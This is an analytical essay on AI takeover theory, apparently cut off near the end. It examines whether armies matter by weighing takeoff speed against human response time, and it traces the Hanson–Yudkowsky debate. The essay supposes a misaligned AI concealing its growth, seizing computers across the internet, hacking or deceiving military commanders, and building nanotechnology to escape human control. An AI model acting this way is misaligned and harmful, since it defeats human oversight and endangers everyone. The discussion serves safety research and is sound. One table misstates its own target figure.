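# Takeoff speed and why armies seemed irrelevant to AI takeover

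## What takeoff speed has to do with armies

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems gain lasting control over the world against the will of humans. Most accounts begin with a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend, and suppose that it becomes far more capable than any human. Three writers shaped the early discussion: Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley; Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University; and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford.

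People who seize power have usually needed soldiers, and so have people who wanted to stop them. Yet existing armies play a small part in the early writing on AI takeover. One main reason was the expectation, which Yudkowsky held and Hanson disputed, that an AI could go from weak to overwhelming within hours or weeks. No army would then have time to stop it, and the AI might not need an army either. These two conclusions need different support.

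### Takeoff, fast and slow

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. How long it lasts is a separate question from when human-level AI arrives, so someone can expect human-level AI soon and still expect a long takeoff. A hard takeoff (also "fast takeoff" or "foom") lasts minutes to weeks. A gradual takeoff, which many writers call soft or slow, takes years and has large, visible effects on the world before it ends.

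Writers draw the boundary between hard and soft takeoff in different places. In *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Sarma (2017) describes a hard takeoff as taking minutes, hours or days, and a soft one as taking many months or years. The *AI Takeoff* reference entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, counts a takeoff of months as hard and one of years or longer as soft. The difference is trivial for most purposes, but it matters for armies because a few months is about how long a government might take to notice a threat, argue about it and act.

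The usual reason for expecting a hard takeoff is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves the design of AI, including its own, and each gain speeds up the next. Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008) explains the idea with a bond. An investor who spends the interest earns the same amount each year, so total earnings after time t are y = mt, where m is the rate of return. If the investor buys more bonds with the interest, the holding grows in proportion to its size, dy/dt = my, which gives exponential growth, y = e^(mt). Yudkowsky thought that an AI working on itself would be like the second case, and that its progress would either stall or accelerate explosively, because growth at a pace comfortable for humans would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

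One commenter on the post objected that m can take any value, which is a fair point about the equation. The curve has the same shape whether an AI doubles its ability every day or every year, but becoming about a thousand times more able takes ten days in the first case and ten years in the second. Yudkowsky did not believe that such mathematics could predict how a takeoff would go. His case for speed also rested on other considerations, such as how quickly a program can get more hardware. He wrote that brains in the human line grew fivefold over some five million years, whereas a successful AI might spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. That makes a hard takeoff conceivable, but how likely it is depends on how much ability the extra hardware adds, which nobody knew in 2008.

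A takeoff can also be local, meaning that one project or one AI pulls far ahead of everyone else. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in a series of blog posts in late 2008, reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools are good at improving one another. UberTool keeps its improvements to itself until it can suddenly undercut most industries on cost. Hanson doubted that anything like this could happen. He pointed to Douglas Engelbart, the computer pioneer whose team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart had the plan, the insight and a skilled group building tools to build better tools, but by the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding. Hanson argued that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community. Yudkowsky thought the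 analogy failed because Engelbart's tools did not rewrite the minds that used them, which made the loop of improvement too weak.

### Two jobs for an army

An army could stop an AI from taking over by surrounding a building, cutting its power or bombing a data centre. To do this in time, humans have to notice the threat, decide how to respond and carry out the response. The total time these three steps take is the response time.

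The 2008 debate did include outside force of this kind, though in abstract form. Yudkowsky proposed additions to Hanson's list of factors that decide how far one competitor can outrun the rest. One was "trust-busting", in which rivals or some outside social force limit the leader's power. Its success would depend on how well they monitor the leader and how well and how fast they enforce the limits. Armed force is the last resort for enforcing them. But Yudkowsky listed trust-busting among the factors that other people tended to focus on, while he focused on how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into its further improvement.

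An AI could also use an army. If it wants lasting control, it has to deal with humans who resist, and it might do so with existing weapons. It could hack the computers that steer drones and relay orders, or work through officers and politicians who believe it serves them. The more militaries hand over to AI systems, the less hacking it would need.

A defence ministry can be much too slow to stop an AI and still have the missiles, vehicles and trained people that the AI would want. Showing that armies could not save humanity therefore does not settle whether an AI would need one.

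### The inference

No single author sets out the whole argument for leaving armies aside. Here is a reconstruction, assembled from claims that Yudkowsky and others made in different places:

1. The takeoff is faster than human response time.
2. The takeoff is local, and outsiders do not notice it until late.
3. The AI has a quick route to physical power of its own.

Existing armies are irrelevant to an AI takeover if three assumptions hold: speed, secrecy, and the AI having its own route to physical power. The first two mean that no army arrives in time to stop the AI, and the third means that the AI does not need to use one.

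Speed and secrecy can partly substitute for each other. If a takeoff lasts for time T, humans notice it at time n after it starts, and they need time R to respond, then an army comes too late whenever T − n is smaller than R. When T is shorter than R, the army is too late even if humans notice the takeoff immediately. A longer takeoff can also end before anyone acts if humans notice it late enough.

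In 2008, a commenter on *Hard Takeoff* thought six months was an unlikely upper limit for a takeoff, and added that humans would probably fail to react even then, because the AI could stay hidden until it was ready to take sole control suddenly. Under Yudkowsky's *What I Think If Not Why* (2008), Hanson remarked that if a takeoff lasted two years and the AI became visible after one, the world might have a year to destroy it. He was told that the discussion concerned a local takeoff, and that projects have kept secrets for two years before. Another reader replied that the longer a takeoff lasts, the less likely it is to stay local, however good the security, since a second AI may be improving elsewhere. That reader granted that some people thought rival AIs made matters worse, but said they might also provide a defence against a takeover. The assumption that takeoff is local therefore supports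 the argument by making secrecy easier and by leaving the defenders without an AI of comparable strength.

### A worked example

Suppose humans need 30 days to respond: ten to be sure of what they are seeing, ten to decide and ten to act. Suppose also that an AI's ability doubles ten times during its takeoff, at even intervals, ending about a thousand times greater than it began. These numbers are all invented. The table shows the remaining warning time, depending on how able the AI has become when somebody notices.

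| Length of takeoff | Noticed at the start | Noticed at 100 times the starting ability | Noticed at 900 times the starting ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 7 days | about 2 days | about 3 hours |
| One year | 365 days | about 122 days | about 7 days |
| Ten years | 3,650 days | about 1,225 days | about 68 days |

In a one-week takeoff, the army is always too late. Even if people detected the AI instantly, the takeoff would end 23 days before the army was ready to move. In a ten-year takeoff, the army has enough time in every column, although the margin in the last is uncomfortably small. In a one-year takeoff, whether the army is ready in time depends entirely on when people detect the AI. If they notice it at a hundred times its starting ability, they have four months and need one, but at nine hundred times they have only a week.

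Late detection is a plausible assumption, because exponential growth looks unimpressive for most of its course. Halfway through the year, the AI in the example has reached only about 3 percent of its final ability. A commenter on *What I Think If Not Why* made the same point about a two-year takeoff, saying that the AI would look like a toy for most of its climb, then like a charming novelty, and then it would be too late. The commenter also asked whether anyone would recognise the window of vulnerability without hindsight, and whether they could gather the political will before it closed.

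The example favours the defenders in two ways. It assumes that a response within 30 days would succeed however capable the AI had become, but an AI with several hundred times its starting ability might defeat the attack. It also holds the response time fixed, even if governments have other urgent decisions to make. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, raises the possibility that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years and force governments to make many decisions that are hard to reverse. A government in that position might take far longer than 30 days to agree on a response. Armed forces with good AI of their own might respond faster, however.

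### Fast minds and slow factories

The speed at which an AI's abilities grow is different from the speed at which the world changes, but the word "takeoff" makes the two easy to confuse. Sarma wrote his note to separate them. He argued that takeoff speed is the rate at which the intelligence of AI systems changes, and that the phrase "intelligence explosion", which evokes a nuclear chain reaction, wrongly suggests that the surroundings must blow up too. He concluded that, if the systems were well designed, a hard takeoff would disrupt society less than a soft one, because more intelligent systems would act with better information and more skill. He was not writing about armies or hostile AI, but a misaligned AI would presumably have the same skill and might use it to keep the world looking ordinary. That would make it easier for the AI to stay hidden, but would not give it physical power.

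Some common definitions blur this line. LessWrong defines takeoff as ending when the AI is superintelligent and capable enough to control the fate of civilisation. Anyone who uses that definition assumes that intelligence brings power over the world, so their "hard takeoff" includes the argument's third premise without a defence of it. *Takeoff*, a textbook section from the French Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, likewise measures takeoff speed by how quickly AI systems become much more powerful and cause major changes in society. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who argues for gradual takeoff, uses the growth of world economic output, which measures the AI only indirectly.

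*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), from the think tank RAND, distinguishes "takeoff", the pace at which capabilities improve, from "diffusion", the pace at which achieved capabilities transform the economy. Language models drafted most of the text and human researchers checked it, but it is useful here for the range of positions it describes. One view is that physical change has to wait for robots, manufacturing and infrastructure, which take time to build. The opposing view is that very capable systems would solve their own deployment problems, so the slow spread of past technologies is a poor guide. The paper also reports that some people are particularly worried about rapid progress inside a laboratory with little immediate effect outside it, because outsiders would not be able to see what is happening.

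An AI that becomes superintelligent inside a laboratory while the economy carries on as before is hard to notice, so defenders lose their warning. But it also has no factories, robots or weapons of its own, which makes an army harder for it to defeat.

Using the invented numbers, suppose the takeoff lasts one week and the AI then needs two years to build machines that can overpower human forces. The army would have no time to respond during the week, but it could respond about 24 times over during the two years, if anyone knew there was something to respond to. The AI would also depend on human workers, supply chains and weapons during those two years for anything large it wanted done in the physical world, so it might have good reason to want an army on its side.

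Commenters under *Hard Takeoff* made this point at the time. One complained that Yudkowsky seemed to expect an AI to take over the world by sitting in a cellar and thinking, when it would have to test its ideas by experiment. Another expected an AI to remain tied to the human economy for some time because it would rely on people to build its parts. These objections show that a rapid rise in intelligence is not evidence of a quick route to physical power, though they don't show that such a route is impossible. A fast takeoff lets an AI start looking for one sooner, but whether one exists depends on chemistry, engineering and the machines already in the world. Yudkowsky thought one did. He called it "rapid infrastructure", meaning a way for an AI to change the physical world on a large scale at its own speed, and his argument that an AI could do without armies depends on it.

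## Why Yudkowsky thought an AI would not need an army, 2006–2008

The idea that machines might improve themselves explosively is older than Yudkowsky's work. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, proposed it in 1965. He reasoned, as Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues summarise in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, that once machines are smart enough to make themselves smarter, they will keep finding further improvements and quickly leave human intelligence far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion. In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, argued that a future with smarter-than-human minds would differ in kind from the present. He thought a mind like ours running much faster would be only a weak form of superintelligence, and suggested that a dog's mind running very fast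 for a thousand years might never arrive at a human insight.

Yudkowsky drew on both ideas to argue that an AI would have no use for an army. He set out the part about speed most fully in *Hard Takeoff*, a blog post from December 2008. He covered the rest, about physical power, in a book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. It was published in 2008 in a volume that Bostrom co-edited, but Yudkowsky's draft dates from August 2006.

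### Fizzle or explode

*Hard Takeoff* uses two bond equations to contrast a roughly constant process that improves something else (y = mt) with a process that improves itself (dy/dt = my). Natural selection improved brains for millions of years while working in much the same way throughout. Human brains then improved technology while staying much the same themselves. An AI that rewrites its own methods of thinking, however, changes the process that does the improving.

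Yudkowsky called the course between stalling and exploding the "soft takeoff keyhole". A summary of *Recursive Self-Improvement*, which he had posted the day before, calls the likelihood of progress on a human scale "unbelievably low". He compared the situation with Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip. Human engineers had produced that exponential curve, and he thought it would be very odd if the curve kept its shape once the improving computers were doing the research themselves.

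The family of equations dy/dt = my^a, which Yudkowsky did not use, helps to show how narrow the keyhole is. Here y is the AI's ability, and a measures how strongly present ability feeds back into growth. The table starts with an ability of 1, sets m to 1, and gives the time the AI needs to become 110,000 times more able.

| Feedback (a) | Kind of growth | Time to reach 100 | Time to reach 10,000 |
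|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Linear | 99 | 9,999 |
| 1/2 | Quadratic | 18 | 198 |
| 1 | Exponential | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| 2 | Infinite at time 1 | 0.99 | 0.9999 |

Growth is exponential only if a is exactly 1, which does look like a keyhole. If a is any higher, ability becomes infinite in a finite time. Yudkowsky mentioned an equation of this kind, dy/dt = e^y, but said that he did not mean it literally, and he accepted that physics sets limits, though probably very high ones. If a is below 1, the AI keeps growing at a falling percentage rate rather than fizzling. If the unit of time is a month, the second row describes a takeoff of many years. So a whole range of diminishing returns leads to gradual progress. The equations therefore don't establish Yudkowsky's claim that the middle course is unlikely, and it has to rest on evidence about how AI research works.

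*Why AI may not foom*, a reply on LessWrong, argues from the limits of software. A program that already has 25 percent of the best possible efficiency can double it only twice, and programmers usually make their biggest gains early, when they choose the right algorithm. The reply also objects to treating schematic differential equations as meaningful. Any fixed task does have a ceiling on efficiency, but the room for improvement depends on how far below it a program starts. A program with a millionth of the best possible efficiency has about twenty doublings left, and nobody knew in 2008 where the first human-level AI would start. Later writers have been more willing to consider a middle course. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses "recursive self-improvement" to cover cases in which AI merely speeds up progress by some multiple, as well as explosions and fizzles.

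In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky compared AI self-improvement to a nuclear reactor. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago built a pile of graphite and uranium in 1942, layer by layer. The reaction would die out if k, the average number of further fissions caused by each fission, was below 1. Fermi calculated that k would reach 1 between layers 56 and 57. The physicists added material slowly and steadily, yet the pile's behaviour changed abruptly at that threshold. Yudkowsky thought that self-improvement might have a threshold too, with a huge difference between an improvement that triggers 0.9994 further improvements on average and one that triggers 1.0006.

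Yudkowsky was right that a small difference can decide whether a chain of improvements stops. If each improvement leads to an average of 0.9994 more, one improvement produces about 1,700 in all before the chain stops, while at 1.0006 the chain can grow without end. But at 1.0006 it takes about 1,155 rounds to double, which is less than twenty minutes if a round lasts a second and 22 years if every round includes a week-long experiment. Yudkowsky expected short rounds because transistors, like neutrons, act much faster than people talk. That is a good reason if AI research is mostly computation, but a weaker one if it is mostly waiting for results.

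A small group of physicists spent years building the reactor with little publicity, but once it was built, events moved at the speed of nuclear reactions. Yudkowsky concluded that slow progress in AI research is no guide to how fast a finished AI would improve, and that nobody should count on much advance warning.

### Where sudden jumps could come from

Self-improvement was the biggest reason Yudkowsky gave for expecting a hard takeoff, but he had others, including that an AI might suddenly get much more computing power. He imagined an AI running on a thousand processors and improving so slowly that it would need another fifty years to make the changes it had already planned. The AI might then take over poorly defended computers across the internet, which could require patient reading of machine code more than genius. It might also sell something and use the money to rent computers legally.

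Yudkowsky allowed that ten thousand times as much computing power might make the AI improve itself only ten times faster. The fifty years would then become five, which is still plenty of time for a government to act. The explosion has to come from each new improvement running on ten thousand times as much hardware, which gives it a greater effect and makes it more likely to lead to another. He compared this to piling more uranium onto a reactor until it goes critical. He did not think extra hardware would do this for a stupid program. Cyc, a long-running project to write common sense into a computer by hand, would not have frightened him even on a computer the size of the Moon. If the extra hardware did set off an explosion, the AI would also have spread far beyond any one building that soldiers could surround.

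Another source of jumps was serial speed, the number of steps a machine can take one after another in a given time. Processors in 2008 ran at about two billion cycles a second, whereas an active neuron fires about a hundred times a second. Yudkowsky suspected that the brain does so much in parallel mainly to make up for this slowness. If researchers learned how to use fast processors for thinking, high-grade thought might jump to the speed of computers. A commenter called his account of the brain plainly false and argued that billions of slow processing elements working together don't need a fast clock. The gap in raw speed is about twenty million to one, but a processor cycle and a neuron firing do different amounts of work, so this ratio does not measure how much faster an AI would think.

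He also expected a jump when an AI became able to do AI theory. To take over its own improvement fully, an AI would have to be able to rewrite *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook of the field, and not just edit its own code. He guessed that this ability would arrive at about the time the AI could handle whatever humans handle, and that the real explosion would start then. One reader replied that an AI good enough to rewrite the textbook might take a long time to build, and that the weaker AIs before it could give years or decades of warning. Progress would also be more gradual if humans added one skill at a time. This matters for armies because someone can accept everything Yudkowsky said about the final explosion and still think that governments would see it coming.

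Yudkowsky found some further support in human evolution. By his figure, humans share about 95 percent of their DNA with chimpanzees, and the two species' brains have a similar overall anatomy, yet only humans went to the Moon. That might mean general intelligence has a critical threshold, where a few last changes make a mind far more powerful. He said this was only weak evidence, since many changes could have built up in the millions of years after the two lines split, and AI built by programmers might develop quite differently.

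### No timetable

Yudkowsky distrusted mathematical forecasts of a takeoff because of all these possible bottlenecks, windfalls and insights. He expected self-improvement to magnify small irregularities, so he made only a qualitative prediction, "AI go FOOM".

A commenter named Phil asked how Yudkowsky could say that a takeoff might last an hour or a day but not six months if he could not make quantitative predictions. Yudkowsky replied that predicting exactly where an asteroid will go is much harder than estimating the size of the small region of space it must pass through to hit the Earth. Similarly, he could not say how long a takeoff would last, but he could say that durations convenient for humans are a small part of all possible durations. He thought an AI would seem to us either stuck or explosive, and that people found this radical only because they had no experience of anything outside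 the human range.

The reply works only if the human range is small, which depends on how one measures it. Suppose that a takeoff could last anywhere from one second to a thousand years, and that every tenfold increase in duration is equally likely. The probability of a takeoff lasting between one month and twenty years is then a little over a fifth. That would make a gradual takeoff less likely than not, but still likely enough to matter to a defence ministry. Phil himself answered that an AI doesn't start from a random point. He argued that humans would do all the early work on it, possibly for many years, which ties at least the start of the process to human speeds.

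In the chapter, Yudkowsky thought sharp jumps in intelligence were the most likely outcome, but he would not give narrow confidence intervals. Hanson, who expected progress to come from many contributors over a long period, disagreed with him about nearly all of this.

### From fast thought to fast machinery

Yudkowsky argued that intelligence had produced guns, in answer to the many people he knew would think it no match for them. Armies would still have the guns even if an AI became vastly more intelligent in a few days, but early humans had also started without impressive natural weapons. They had no great claws, teeth or armour, and other animals could not have guessed that they would one day ride in tanks. Humans beat lions and wolves by inventing a new kind of fight. This is a good answer to anyone who judges power only by today's weapons. But humans took hundreds of thousands of years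 to get from spears to tanks, and they learned by trial and error, so we can learn little from the example about how quickly an AI could do something similar.

Yudkowsky argued from the physical limits on thought that an AI could think much faster than a human. Signals travel along the fastest nerve fibres at 150 metres a second, about half a millionth of the speed of light. Each operation at a synapse, the junction between two neurons, uses more than a million times the energy that thermodynamics requires. He concluded that physics would permit a brain of the same size to run a million times faster. It could do a year's thinking in 31 seconds and a thousand years' in about eight and a half hours. The first powerful AI might still be far slower than physics permits.

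Yudkowsky thought it a failure of imagination to assume that a fast-thinking AI would remain limited by slow physical tools. He asked readers to picture a human civilisation locked in a box, able to affect the outside world only through mechanical arms that move a few thousandths of a millimetre per second. Its inhabitants would devote all their creativity to building faster arms. He thought an AI would do the same, and that the natural place to look was chemistry, because molecules interact within tiny fractions of a second. The engineer Eric Drexler had analysed molecular-scale arms that could perform more than a million operations a second. Such arms would be part of molecular nanotechnology, hypothetical machines that build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves.

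In one route Yudkowsky imagined, an AI would work out how proteins fold and use that knowledge to design proteins that act as simple machinery. It would get the materials through outside suppliers and couriers, then use its first crude machines to build better ones. He guessed that this would take about a week once the AI could solve the folding problem.

Yudkowsky added that at a millionfold speedup, a week is 19,500 subjective years, in which the AI might think of something better. The correct figure is about 19,200. He seems to have rounded the time the AI needs for a subjective year down to 31 seconds, but the difference does not affect his argument.

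More importantly, the speedup applies only to thinking. The AI would have thousands of subjective years to study the result of an experiment, but the experiment itself would take as long as the chemistry and delivery required. If the first design worked, a week might be enough. If the AI had to order, test and correct its designs fifty times at a week each, it would need about a year, and humans who took a month to respond, as in the earlier example, would no longer be too slow. *Contra EY*, a later post, raises this kind of doubt by pointing out that the Wright brothers took four years to build their first successful prototype.

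Yudkowsky did not claim to know that the protein route would work. He said he was inventing it and was not smart enough to know the shortest path. His confidence came from the number of paths there might be. A hacker can combine several small weaknesses in a computer system to gain complete control, and Yudkowsky expected an AI to combine physical capabilities in the same way and to choose another path whenever one was blocked. This makes his view hard to refute, since a chemist who finds a fatal flaw in the protein route has ruled out only that route. The view is also hard to confirm, because Yudkowsky had no worked example of a path that succeeds, only the general expectation that a mind much better than ours would find one.

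### "Marching robot armies"

Molecular nanotechnology was Yudkowsky's main example of rapid infrastructure. It met his definition because its basic operations are fast and atoms are a plentiful supply of identical parts, so the machines could copy themselves exponentially. Once an AI had such machines, he argued, events would no longer happen at human speed. It would be too late to oppose the AI before a person had even finished thinking that something must be done, and the AI could then rebuild the solar system.

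Yudkowsky wrote that an AI with rapid infrastructure "need not bother with marching robot armies", or with blackmail or subtle economic coercion. This is his clearest statement from the period that armies would be irrelevant, but it applies only once the AI has that infrastructure. In his own story, the AI spends the week before that relying on laboratories and couriers run by humans. If the week turned into years, the AI might want an army. *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, a page on the website of his 2025 book, has the AI use human industry until it develops something better.

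Robot armies also appear earlier in the chapter, as an example of how not to think about the future. Yudkowsky complained that storytellers announce that AIs will attack with marching robot armies, or cure cancer, without saying which kinds of AI would do so and why. He objected partly to forecasting what "AIs" in general will do, because he wanted people to think about how to build an AI whose effects would be good, and such forecasts didn't help with that.

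Yudkowsky saw the range of human ability as a small dot on a much longer scale, and he doubted that AI would cross the whole distance from an amoeba to the least intelligent human and then stop at the level of a genius. He did describe a world in which AI stopped there and armies would matter. A single hostile AI would be about as dangerous as a hostile human genius. Many AIs might lead to something like a conflict between nations, with an AI tribe that could defeat the human tribe in war or dominate it economically. He wrote that people often imagine a smarter-than-human AI as a human genius because a strong but beatable opponent makes for a good story.

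That argument makes it unlikely that AI would stay at the human level for good, but it does not show how quickly AI would pass through that level. The comparison with nations would make sense for an AI that spent ten years near the level of the best human experts, whether as an opponent or as a general. So here too, the case that an AI would not need an army relies on a fast takeoff.

### The first mover

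A fast takeoff followed by the rapid building of infrastructure would give a great advantage to the first AI to achieve both. Yudkowsky used the term "first-mover effect" for cases where the future of intelligent life from Earth depends mainly on the nature of the first mind to pass some key threshold, such as the point where self-improvement sustains itself. His example was humans, who were only slightly ahead of chimpanzees in evolutionary terms but ended up with all the technology.

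This affected what Yudkowsky thought governments could do. He distinguished "majoritarian" strategies, in which most people cooperate and the law deals with the rest, from "local" ones, which a single group can carry out. A majoritarian strategy, such as penalising researchers whose AIs cause damage, could work if one careless researcher could do only serious but limited harm. It would fail if a single AI could cause a global catastrophe. Yudkowsky concentrated on the case in which the first AI has to be safe, because he thought it likely and because plans made for slow-growing AIs could fail disastrously in it. If AIs did not improve in sharp jumps, he thought it should still be possible to switch to making most AIs safe.

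He also didn't expect the authorities to find much to guard or attack. States that want to stop the spread of nuclear weapons can watch for plutonium, enriched uranium and large plants. He wrote that the raw materials for AI were already everywhere, down to the computer in a dishwasher, and that only knowledge was missing. He could imagine regulations that controlled a small number of very expensive supercomputers, but he didn't think a dangerous AI would necessarily need one. If it didn't, an army would have no obvious installation to bomb. This argument depends on how much computing power a dangerous AI requires, and he admitted that its builders need less understanding when they have better hardware.

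### Absolute power as a design assumption

Yudkowsky had another reason for ignoring armies, which would hold even if his forecasts were wrong. He wanted designers to make AIs that would be safe however powerful they became. He had already argued for this in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a work on how to design a benevolent AI, using the example of a toll bridge. A conservative investor assumes that half as many people as expected will pay to cross, while a conservative engineer assumes that ten times as many will cross, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. He thought that AI forecasters and designers should often start from opposite assumptions too.

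| Matter | Cautious forecaster | Cautious AI designer |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff | Slow, taking months or years | Hard, taking weeks or hours |
| Physical power | The AI works within the world economy and the existing balance of power | The AI has its own strong nanotechnology |
| Human control | Someone can always pull the plug | The first version has to be right |

The existing balance of power in the second row includes armed forces, so the designer leaves them out on purpose. Yudkowsky argued that an AI that stays friendly when it has nanotechnology will probably stay friendly when it controls traffic lights, but the reverse may not hold. He immediately added that he also considered an extremely powerful AI after a very fast takeoff the most likely outcome.

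He kept to this rule in the chapter, where he called it a "conservative engineering assumption" that an AI would have absolute power. He argued that if an AI would hurt people when it had unlimited power, its design was wrong, whether or not it ever got that power. A method for making AI safe therefore could not assume that the programmers could monitor the AI against its will or threaten it with superior military force. He thought the only indispensable protection was an AI that did not want to do harm.

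The rule "assume that the AI can defeat any army" is sound engineering advice, and it does not depend on nanotechnology. A plan that relies on an army to contain an AI fails if the army is late, if the AI has deceived it or if the AI commands it. But the rule is a safety margin for designers, and someone who reads it as "the AI will not need an army" has mistaken it for a prediction. Yudkowsky's writing makes this mistake easy, because he held both views and often stated them together.

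Yudkowsky assumed very large jumps in intelligence because this was the conservative assumption for his purpose, because it discouraged people from building AIs they did not understand, and because he thought such jumps probable. He wrote that in a field where slow improvement was the conservative assumption, he would demand plans that still worked if an AI stayed near the human level for years or longer.

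Military planning is arguably such a field. An official deciding how much of a missile force to automate gains nothing by assuming that AI will be all-powerful, because the decision would then make no difference. It matters if AI spends years able to misuse the missiles but unable to do without them. By Yudkowsky's standard for conservative planning, the official should therefore prepare for a slow takeoff, even if a fast one is more likely.

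## Weapons, deterrence and reaction time in the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate, 2008–2011

In a debate on their shared blog in late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky discussed nuclear missiles, total war and the chance of destroying an AI before it grew too strong. They disagreed about how fast an AI would grow and how far ahead of everyone else it would get, and most of what they said about weapons follows from that. Neither thought existing weapons were useless in general. Old arsenals still protect their owners if progress is gradual and many countries share it, but probably not if one project can leave the rest of the world behind in a few days.

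### Growth for everyone, or for one

Hanson tried early on to pin down the disagreement. In *Setting the Stage*, he considered whether a single hand-built AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put the chance below 1 percent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent.

Hanson expected very rapid change. Growth had sped up abruptly with the arrival of humans, farming and industry, and he thought another such transition might be due within a century. It would take a few years at most, and afterwards the world economy would double every week to every month. But he expected this growth to spread across much of the world, in which case many countries' armed forces would presumably improve together.

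Hanson's main reason was that information leaks. Our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth, but the first farmers and the first industrialists gained a much smaller advantage. Hanson attributed this to people copying one another and sharing standards. A secretive company like UberTool would have to do without outside help. Hanson doubted that even Engelbart would have done much better if he had travelled forward in time to see modern software demonstrated, since he would still have lacked the many small insights behind it.

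*Debating Yudkowsky*, a post Hanson published in July 2011, described what would prove him wrong. One team would have to discover a large new insight into how to organise a mind and build an AI around it, and that AI would have to find the next such insight faster than all the other teams combined. Hanson thought this unlikely, because studies of innovation find that most of its value comes from many small improvements. Yudkowsky had compared the advantage of such an AI to that of humans over chimpanzees, and Hanson replied that humans had won by using language to accumulate culture, which chimpanzees could not copy. The history of innovation is better evidence about people improving their tools than about a machine that can redesign its own mind, which Hanson accepted would be new.

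Hanson also objected to the idea that a small group could outgrow the world. In November 2008 he posted *Dreams of Autarky*, extracts from an essay he wrote in 1999. He thought futurists expected far too much autarky, or self-sufficiency. They imagined space colonies that needed almost nothing from Earth, although a self-sufficient colony under the sea or in Antarctica would be easier to build and hardly anyone wanted one. They also imagined Drexler's molecular factories making everything on the spot, but such a factory would need to automate quality control, waste management and error recovery as well as control individual atoms. Hanson thought the idea of one small group racing ahead on its own advances rested on the same mistake. Isolated groups become more capable over time, but groups that trade do too, and they stay well ahead.

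Yudkowsky answered that molecular machinery would be easier to automate than a factory floor, because its parts behave regularly and no people wander through it. But he agreed that automation would probably increase gradually. A reader of *Total Nano Domination*, Yudkowsky's post from the same day, asked why a group with such machinery would refuse to use the outside world's resources. The reader gave the example of Google, which used what others made without sharing everything it built. An AI could similarly buy whatever it needed while keeping its own improvements secret. But a government can order the AI's suppliers to stop far more easily than it can find and bomb a hidden computer.

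### Self-copying machines and old missiles

Yudkowsky used nanotechnology in *Total Nano Domination* as a simpler and less worrying case than AI. He began with computers, which had never given one country the supreme military advantage that the atomic bomb briefly gave the United States. Nanotechnology might be different, because machines that can build their own solar cells might let their owner grow without much outside help.

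Yudkowsky cited an estimate by the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas that some self-copying machines could spread through the Earth in two days. If a hundred groups were racing to build such machines and one finished a week before the others, its lead would therefore seem long enough to take over the world.

Yudkowsky then explained why it might not be. A machine that copies itself is not yet a weapon, and its owner also needs fusion bombs, bacteria that spy on people or some other means of governing, all of which take a great deal of design and engineering. Unless someone has already published tested designs for weapons that the new machines can build, a week may be far too short.

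He also pointed out that self-copying comes in degrees. A machine might make 50, 90 or 99 percent of its own parts and still need one expensive computer chip from elsewhere. If twenty-five countries are racing and share some of their results, there is never a time when one country has the technology and the others have nothing. When the leader's machines can copy themselves from raw materials in the environment, its rivals may already have machines that copy themselves from specially prepared ones. The countries also still have their older weapons, including intercontinental nuclear missiles, which Yudkowsky wrote would deter a country with crude nanotechnology. In this scenario nobody gets a sudden military advantage and the world is safe, although he put a question mark after "safe".

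This doesn't contradict his claim in the 2008 chapter that an AI would not need robot armies, because the AI in the chapter already has fast, finished machinery, while the countries in the blog post are still developing theirs. Yudkowsky evidently thought that ordinary deterrence could work in a gradual race between roughly equal competitors.

Yudkowsky's question was about the period in which countries see the technology coming. He asked what would happen to mutual assured destruction, the standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could retaliate, if American intelligence concluded that Russia was a year away from self-copying machines. He didn't answer, but a country that expects its missiles to be worthless in a year has a reason to use them, or threaten to, before then.

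Shulman and Armstrong (2011) discussed deterrence more directly in an outline for a paper on AI arms races. Carl Shulman, who worked at Yudkowsky's institute, had written guest posts for the 2008 debate. He and Stuart Armstrong thought that better drones would not greatly upset the balance between leading militaries, because a state that lagged slightly could defend itself with older weapons, including nuclear ones. They worried about a state that used AI to speed up all its research. Rivals only a few months behind it might be many generations behind in technology. A lead that large would be much more likely than a one-generation lead to let the state safely disarm a nuclear power.

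Leads of that length have been common. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. The United States did not make its four-year monopoly permanent, but Shulman and Armstrong thought the winner of an AI race could do so with much less money and loss of life. That depends on how soon the winner can manufacture what its AI invents. The rival's missiles still work until the winner has built something that can disable them, even if the winner's designs are ten generations ahead.

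### A day's lead and fifty minutes' lead

Yudkowsky then supposed that the world reached full nanotechnology gradually and safely. The next race would be for uploads, computer models of individual human brains that think as their originals did. Several teams would have uploads that still had seizures and memory faults. One team would get its uploads working well enough to do research a day before anyone else.

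Yudkowsky thought that in a world with nanotechnology, computers might run these uploads at ten thousand times human speed. After an hour, about a year for the uploads, they might have found a way to run at a hundred thousand times human speed. Another hour would then give them more than ten years, perhaps enough to reach a million times human speed and start making themselves more intelligent, while the rival teams still had most of their day to wait.

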